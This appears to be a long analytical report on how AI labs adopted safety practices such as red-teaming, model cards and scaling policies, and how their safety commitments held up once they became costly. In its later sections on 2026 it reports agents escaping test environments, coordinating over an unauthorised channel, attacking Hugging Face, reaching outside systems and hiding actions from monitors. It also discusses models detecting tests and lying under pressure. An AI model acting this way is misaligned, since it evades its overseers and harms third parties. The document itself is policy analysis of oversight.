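| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Team from 2018 | Transparency notes, 2019 | By March 2025 (at most 18) | Has a framework |
| Meta | 2019 | Instagram system cards, 2022 | February 2025 (17) | Publishes long safety reports on new models |
| Amazon | By 2024, for its Nova models | AI Service Cards, 2022 | By March 2025 (at most 18) | Has a framework |
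| xAI | August 2025 | August 2025 | Draft in February 2025 (17), full version in August (23) | Publishes system cards; revised its framework in June |
| DeepSeek | 2025, in a paper on its R1 model | Basic model cards | None by June 2026 (over 32) | Has signed a Chinese industry pledge |
| Alibaba | Little public evidence | Basic model cards | None by June 2026 (over 32) | Has signed the Chinese pledge |
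| Zhipu | Little public evidence | Basic model cards | None by June 2026 (over 32) | Has signed the Chinese and Seoul pledges |
| Mistral | Little public evidence | Basic model cards | None by June 2026 (over 32) | Has signed the Seoul pledge and the EU's code |

The dates when companies adopted red-teaming and documentation fit the earlier evidence that they would have adopted both without early safety teams. Microsoft, for example, was publishing notes on its AI products the same year OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2.

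Scaling policies spread differently from the other two practices. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind did so after eight months. The quickest company in the comparison group took 17 months, and half of that group still has no public policy. Labs with early safety researchers were therefore about a year faster. Scaling policies also have the most distinctive content of the three practices, since they deal almost entirely with catastrophe.

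### The Seoul deadline and the EU's code

The pledge that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 explains much of the timing of their safety frameworks. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and all 12 had signed the pledge. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows that six of the other eight signatories had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI on its own devices.

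Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their safety frameworks by the month of the summit. Eight more companies had published theirs by March 2025, just after the deadline. Over the next nine months, only the chip company NVIDIA moved from METR's list of missing frameworks to its list of published ones. Adoption nearly stopped after the deadline, though it should have continued if companies were acting mainly because their models were becoming more dangerous.

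A company that already planned to publish a framework would have been more willing to sign the promise in Seoul, so the signatures alone are weak evidence that the promise led companies to publish. The timing is better evidence. Meta published a week before the Paris summit, which was the deadline, and xAI published a draft on the summit's opening day. *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, from the Center for AI Policy, also notes that Meta did not act entirely at its own discretion, because it had made the promise in Seoul. But companies faced very little consequence for breaking it. Mistral and Zhipu signed and had still published no framework two years later.

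The EU's code explains less, since its final text came out in July 2025, too late to affect the first wave. Signing it also doesn't predict which companies have a framework. Meta refused to sign and has one, while Mistral signed and has no public one. Mistral may have given regulators an unpublished one, since the code doesn't require companies to publish everything. But European and American law seems to have influenced later revisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that five companies issued or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

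Governments set the Seoul deadline, but they asked for a kind of document that METR and Anthropic had already worked out, so the deadline still depended in part on the work of early safety researchers.

### Meta, from LLaMA to Muse

Meta restricted its early language models in much the way OpenAI had restricted GPT-2. In May 2022 it published the smaller versions of OPT but gave the largest, with 175 billion parameters, only to researchers who applied. It said it was following guidelines from the Partnership on AI, which had discussed risky publications with OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI's policy staff may plausibly have influenced Meta through those discussions.

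In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case and forbade commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and Meta could no longer control who had them. In March a team at Stanford turned the smallest LLaMA model into a chatbot for less than $600.

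One dishonest recipient can undo a release limited to trusted researchers. If each of 1,000 recipients has a 0.1% chance of leaking a model, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to complain about the leak of the first Llama model. Meta responded by becoming more open, and in July 2023 it let anyone download Llama 2 and let nearly all companies use it commercially. More than 350 people had red-teamed the model, and Meta had checked whether it could help make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Meta copied these tests quickly, since OpenAI had described similar ones for GPT-4 only four months earlier.

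Meta took far longer to address loss of control. Its first framework dates from February 3, 2025, according to the entry *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The Center for AI Policy criticised the framework for covering only misuse. Meta added loss of control in April 2026, three years after OpenAI published the results of ARC's test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself. The delay fits the earlier estimate that tests for autonomy depended more on early safety researchers than tests for weapons did.

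The new version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers two ways of losing control. Meta might lose the ability to evaluate a model before release, for example because the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Or it might lose the ability to monitor a model in use, because the model disables the monitors or learns to evade them. The framework includes only harms that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreparable. Meta leaves more gradual harms to other processes.

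Much of this is recognisably borrowed from other labs. "Scaling" is Anthropic's word, "preparedness" is OpenAI's, and Meta has promised a "model spec", which is OpenAI's name for its published rules on how models should behave. Meta also reports its models' results on Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness, and on Anthropic's test of harmful behaviour by AI agents.

On April 8, 2026, Meta announced the framework and a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Because Meta released the framework and the first assessment under it together, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had chosen its thresholds with the result in mind.

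The next report, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), is more informative because the rules were already public. Without safeguards, the model reached the "high" threshold for chemical and biological risk, and Meta couldn't rule out that it did so for cybersecurity too. Meta judged that refusals, user monitoring and other safeguards reduced both risks to "moderate or lower", and released the model in July.

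| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking challenges solved (Cybench) | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Successful attempts to get round safeguards (StrongREJECT) | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| Harmful behaviour as an agent (lower is better) | 47.7 | 1.1 |
| Situational awareness (higher means more aware) | 29.3 | 55.1 |

The last two rows show that the model behaved much better as an agent but also became much more aware of its situation. A model that can recognise a test may behave well only while being tested.

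Meta has also weakened its response to the most serious risks. Under its 2025 framework, it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*. The 2026 framework replaces this with "Develop with Mitigations" and lets work continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The practical difference may be small if Meta sets a strict limit, but the Chief AI Officer, who oversees the process, is also responsible for Meta's progress in AI.

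### xAI

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, eight years after he helped found OpenAI partly out of fear of uncontrolled AI. On February 10, 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework (xAI, 2025) that would apply only to models "not currently in development", and promised an update within three months. The draft therefore did not cover Grok 3, which xAI launched a week later. xAI issued a second draft on February 20 and repeated the promise.

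xAI missed its own deadline in May. In July it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) described such a card as an industry standard. The article treated the missing card as news, which is good evidence that publishing one had become a norm.

Microsoft sold access to Grok 4 despite its own evaluations, which found the model less aligned than others it had tested and sold directly, with a higher risk of harmful output. It gave customers some other protection by including these findings as a warning on the model's product page.

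xAI published its full framework on August 20, 2025, about six weeks after the launch, and a model card for Grok 4 came out at the same time. Unlike most labs, xAI set some numerical limits. For loss of control, a model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they don't believe when someone puts them under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the framework did very little to reduce risk, and a comment under it calls lying under pressure almost irrelevant to misalignment. That goes too far, because a model that lies readily is harder to supervise. But a developer could meet this limit with a model that lies 49% of the time.

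xAI's later revisions also followed outside deadlines. xAI dated its next framework December 31, 2025, the day before California's SB 53 took effect. xAI (2026) dated the one after that June 30, about a month before the European Commission could start enforcing its rules, and used the EU's term "systemic risk". Only the August 2025 version had no obvious legal or diplomatic deadline, and it followed public criticism.

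xAI's practice has improved. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, hacking and manipulation. xAI also began publishing Grok's standing instructions in 2025, when unauthorised changes to them caused two scandals. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only xAI and Anthropic publish these instructions.

xAI is probably the best available answer to the question of what OpenAI would have done with the same founders but no safety team. Musk had the same worry as the other founders in 2015, and had more money in 2023. A worried founder was still not enough to produce a system card on time. xAI was also trying to catch up with rivals, which OpenAI in 2016 was not, so the comparison probably exaggerates what OpenAI's team added. But it does count against the idea that safety-minded founders would simply have arranged for the same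 work in some other way.

### Chinese labs and Chinese rules

China's binding rules mainly concern content. A company that offers generative AI to the public must remove unlawful output, retrain the model if necessary and report the problem to the authorities. Catastrophic risk appears mostly in voluntary documents. A national standard on risk management lists weapons development and loss of control among the risks companies should look for, and the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends strict controls to prevent the use of advanced AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Shanghai and Shenzhen require advance assessments of high-risk systems, but the Future of Life Institute says these local rules don't apply directly to DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu.

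All three have signed safety commitments from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Signatories promise to define realistic baselines for risk, test their models and infrastructure, and examine misuse in "frontier fields" more closely. None has turned the commitments into a public framework of its own. One of the institute's reviewers called them generic.

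The reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba an F for existential safety and a C− for present-day harms, well above Meta's D−. This is roughly what one would expect from companies that closely follow the law in a country that regulates content. It also suggests that rules can replace an early safety team for ordinary harms, but only those the rules cover.

Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. No corporate leader at the other eight companies in the index signed it. Zhipu still has no framework, which makes it a second case, after xAI, where a leader's worry didn't lead to the usual documents.

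The Chinese documents weren't developed independently either. Chinese officials attended the 2023 summit in Britain where governments discussed misuse and loss of control, two years before the second version of the governance framework came out. A Chinese standard that mentions loss of control may therefore be evidence that the early researchers' concerns had spread to China.

### Independent grades

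The latest index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Viktoriya Krakovna co-founded before she joined DeepMind, came out in July 2026 and grades nine companies. Seven outside reviewers looked at evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Each reviewer graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

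| Company | Score out of 4.3 | Overall | Present-day harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.88 | D− | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | C− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | F |
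| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The three labs with roots in the early safety teams have the top three scores, averaging 2.32, while the other six labs average 0.75. Small differences in score mean little, since xAI missed a D− by 0.05 points, but rounding cannot explain the gap between the two groups.

It is less clear what the gap measures. The institute campaigns against the uncontrolled development of superintelligence, and several reviewers are known for the same concern. Companies can earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing the October 2025 statement it organised. Labs with early safety researchers should do well on these criteria, because people from the same intellectual tradition as those researchers wrote the questions.

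The evidence also comes mostly from the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, so a low grade can reflect silence as well as poor practice. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims, and it doesn't assess how well they protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. Some of the evidence was also out of date. The institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026, but its grading sheets list xAI's August 2025 framework instead of the December 2025 replacement.

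The grades for present-day harms are a partial check, because they draw on standard safety tests as well as documents. The three leading labs also score highest in this area, but their lead over Zhipu and Alibaba is much smaller. Giving this area more weight and published frameworks less would keep roughly the same leaders and move the Chinese labs closer to them.

### Other differences between the labs

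Labs copy one another, which makes the early researchers look less important than they were. Meta could build on Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's weapons tests and DeepMind's stealth tests. It took 17 months to copy a scaling policy and would presumably have taken longer to invent one.

Safety researchers have also moved to labs that started without safety teams. The contact for Meta's 2026 report on Muse Spark 1.1 is Nathaniel Li, first author on a widely used test of weapons knowledge from the Center for AI Safety. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI since 2023. Neither company had existential-safety researchers in 2018, but both did by 2026. Mistral is last in the index even though its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, came from DeepMind, so working at a lab with a safety team evidently isn't enough to make a founder want one.

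Safety-minded founders bias the comparison in the opposite direction, toward overstating the researchers' influence, because the founders attracted those researchers and deserve some of the credit. The example of xAI suggests that founders account for only part of the difference, but it is a single company.

How a company releases its models also affects which safety practices it can use. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Mistral have built much of their business on publishing weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer loses the controls that an API provides, and users can train away the model's refusals. Staged access and monitoring therefore make little sense for such a company, and a scaling policy leaves it with a harsher choice between publishing the weights and withholding them. Meta wrote its most detailed safety reports after it began offering its leading model through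 its own app and an API, which made many of the safeguards in those reports possible. This change of business may explain Meta's improvement as well as a change in its attitude to safety would.

Finally, the comparison mostly covers what companies publish, which can differ from what they do. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but Meta sought and won an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. Highly ranked companies can show the same gap. In July 2026, the institute judged OpenAI the strongest company on risk assessment, and that same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests.

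## What happened to the commitments when they became costly

A lab can publish a model card or a safety framework fairly easily, but removing a popular chief executive, turning down a defence contract or stopping a training run is much harder. From late 2023 onwards, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had to decide whether to keep promises that required steps this difficult.

### Five days in November 2023

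OpenAI's founders had designed its structure so that the board could put safety ahead of money. A nonprofit controlled the company, most directors held no shares in it, and the Charter said OpenAI's main duty was to humanity. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had joined the board in 2021.

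Keeping Altman out would probably have destroyed the company. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. According to the letter, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company collapse "would be consistent with the mission". Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

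The OpenAI board's dispute with Sam Altman may not have been mainly about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed his firing for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in him, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so she at least saw a connection to safety.

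OpenAI's board had the formal power over a lab that DeepMind's founders never got from Google, but it couldn't exercise that power when the staff, the investors and the company that supplied its computers opposed it. OpenAI's employees had enough influence to overturn the board's decision, and nearly all of them used it to do so.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. That amount was fixed, so the promise would have become easier to keep as the company bought more computers. If OpenAI's total computing power had doubled every year, the promised amount would have fallen to 2.5% of the total after three years.

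Keeping the promise still meant taking processors away from products and new models. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never came close to getting the promised 20% of computing power and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. He wanted the company to put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models.

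Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer response, Altman and Greg Brockman listed safety work the company had already done and said there was no proven playbook for reaching AGI. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, a change it described as integrating the work more deeply.

Integration can be a reasonable choice, since safety researchers who work closely with product teams may get more of their ideas used. But OpenAI had promised a specific amount of computing power, and in its reply it didn't say how much the team had received. The promise was much more specific than anything in the Charter, yet nobody outside the company could check whether it was kept, because OpenAI didn't publish how it allocated its computing power.

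### Google's weapons pledge

Google's 2018 AI Principles ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Later that year, Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract because of the principles. On February 4, 2025, it removed both bans in a post that Demis Hassabis co-wrote.

Alex Turner, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that a judgement about whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms replaced the commitments. According to Turner, Hassabis defended the change by saying that Google had to work with governments so that democratic values would win out, and told staff that the principles hadn't changed.

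Turner objects that a real principle has to bind a company before a tempting case comes up, which case-by-case judgement can't do. Google can still turn down a weapons project, and apparently did when an ethics review led it to stop bidding for a drone contract. But its staff can no longer point to a rule that excludes such work before negotiations start.

The pledge came from a protest by ordinary employees and from the conditions the founders set when they sold DeepMind, so its removal is weak evidence about the early safety team. Some people from the early safety period had also made a personal promise. In 2018 Hassabis, Shane Legg and DeepMind itself signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, as did Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist.

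### The Pentagon's terms

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's existing contract ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In late February the Pentagon told the company to drop those limits within days or be designated a "supply chain risk".

After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon gave the military and its contractors six months to stop using the company's products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Fortune (2026) reported in May that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to those Anthropic rejected. OpenAI claimed that its contract had the same limits as Anthropic's, but some analysts found wide loopholes in it.

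Anthropic could have lost many of its largest business customers as well as a contract, because Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, at first said that military contractors had to stop using Claude even for unrelated work. Hegseth later backed down on that point, according to Turner. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development in the same week that it refused the Pentagon. Part of the difference is probably that refusing put sales at risk, whereas a long pause might have lost the company its place among the leading labs. The refusal may also have attracted customers and recruits, so its net effect on the company is hard to estimate.

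At Google, Turner spent about two months trying to prevent a similar deal. About 250 colleagues signed his petition asking Dean to oppose it. Turner reasoned that losing 100 ordinary engineers would barely affect Google, but losing Dean would badly damage its work on Gemini. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and Pentagon officials then worried that Google might later back out of a contract.

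Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body. The body would not be able to block a contract, but managers would have to disclose each year to the company's AI staff any cases where they had overruled it. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to their own staff, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months.

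News of Google's deal came out on April 27. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that such contracts were worth up to $200 million each, and that this one bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight. Turner says the wording is only that Google's AI "should not" be used this way, which isn't binding. Google also agreed that it could not veto lawful military decisions and that it would adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

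More than 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal. Within days, British staff at Google DeepMind had voted to unionise, as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Turner resigned and published his account in July. Dean left by early August, though there is no public evidence that the deal was the reason.

Turner concludes that trying to influence Google from "a seat at the table" has failed. He acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and he knew of one senior person working hard to stop the deal, so there may have been more resistance than he could see. Still, the result was close to what the Pentagon wanted. In 2018 staff had used a much larger petition to persuade Google to give up a contract, but the government wasn't threatening suppliers who refused then. By April 2026 Google's competitors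 had accepted the terms, and the treatment of Anthropic had shown what could happen to a company that refused.

### The pauses of 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face began when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real systems outside the test. Two of the affected companies hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

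Both companies stopped some work, and each stopped again later in the year.

| Company | Dates | What it stopped | Stated reason | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release; its largest planned run waited longer | The Hugging Face attack | The largest run restarted on August 28 |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, described on August 31 | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of training | Its test breaches | It resumed in stages |
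| OpenAI | September 20 to October 1 | Training and testing its most capable models, and running them with tools | An agent that gained limited internet access | Training resumed after security repairs |
| Anthropic | November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text | Better security and alignment | Still in force in early December |

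OpenAI's September pause did not affect ChatGPT or customers' access to released models. Its monitors had raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the agent's escape, and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned that training run. Before restarting others, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it found no easy way for the agents to escape without its monitors detecting them.

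Some press reports gave a different cause for the pause. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* linked it to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer, behavior OpenAI had disclosed a few hours before announcing the pause. Either way, OpenAI was responding to something its agents had done, and no threshold in its Preparedness Framework required it to stop.

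The framework did affect how OpenAI explained itself. It titled its September statement "Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities", using the name of its highest threshold. Safety criteria also seem to have delayed a product. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse in safety tests, so that it had time to meet its standards. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17.

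Of the four delays, only Anthropic's in November seems not to have been forced by an accident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that the company had decided its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than the company had at the time. Anthropic's first scaling policy used much the same reasoning, although by the time of the delay the policy no longer required a pause. The company used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

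Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead, while OpenAI's 11 days in September would be about an eighth. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

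Critics doubt that these pauses cost as much as the companies claim. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders did not see the original start date for Anthropic's training run or the standard it has to meet, and that the company kept releasing products. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October filing for its stock market listing. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule did change, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after the first pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

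Others think the pauses are far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If he is right, a six-week delay matters mainly as evidence that a company can pause at all.

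### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, before any of these pauses had been announced, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement.

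An earlier staff letter, in 2024, had much less support from the top. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk and to let employees raise concerns anonymously. They wanted protection from their managers, some of whom signed the later letter in 2026. According to TIME, the staff said that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they worried about weren't yet regulated.

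According to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, the signatories included Amodei, who had led OpenAI's safety work in 2017, Sutskever, and Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter is therefore good evidence that people with this concern now run large parts of the industry, but weaker evidence that junior staff can change a company's decisions. Nearly a quarter of the signatories still withheld their names.

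The letter didn't ask for a pause, and its signatories argued that no company or country could slow development alone. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) describes critics who suspected the letter was an attempt to write rules favouring the leading companies, and who asked why the labs needed Washington's permission to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic soon showed that a company can stop alone for a few weeks. The signatories' argument is much stronger for a year-long pause, during which several competitors could overtake the company.

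Anthropic mentioned the letter in its August post about the pauses and promised to say more about coordination. Amodei's two essays followed. The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack, which had become public less than two weeks before the letter, or from Amodei's own views. The staff probably made it easier for him to argue that slowing down had wide support.

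OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limits for the whole industry. On November 22, Pachocki suggested that labs agree not to exceed a capability ceiling until they can monitor models better. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that eight days later, Altman and Brockman backed the idea of safeguards tied to successive thresholds and said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". They complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Their proposal would apply the approach of one company's scaling policy to all of them, but no company has yet agreed to a ceiling.

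### Were the norms decoration?

The earlier cases support a cynical reading of these commitments. Executives could withdraw the computing power promised to OpenAI's Superalignment team and Google's ban on AI for weapons, and the people who relied on those promises had no way to enforce them. OpenAI's board had formal power but lacked the support to use it. The main exception is Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demands, but in that case the chief executive wanted to keep the promise.

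The pauses are harder to dismiss. OpenAI would almost certainly have stopped some work after July even with no tradition of safety research, because its agents had broken into another company's computers and its lawyers would have insisted. But it might have restarted as soon as engineers had fixed the security flaw. To do more than that, it needed monitors that watched for misbehaviour by its own models and people who knew how to test them.

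Some of those people came from outside. METR, which grew out of the team that tested GPT-4 for self-copying, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An ordinary security firm could have found many of the other weaknesses, but would have been less likely to ask whether a model could hide from its developer. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

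Amodei thinks norms also survive because companies compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI, and that spreading its practices isn't worth it if even the best of them are inadequate.

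Competition of this kind can fairly easily spread practices such as embedding an evaluator or waiting two weeks, but it is less likely to sustain a pause that lets a rival take the lead. Amodei says he will extend Anthropic's delay beyond January if security and alignment aren't good enough by then. He would now have to explain that decision to public shareholders as well as staff.
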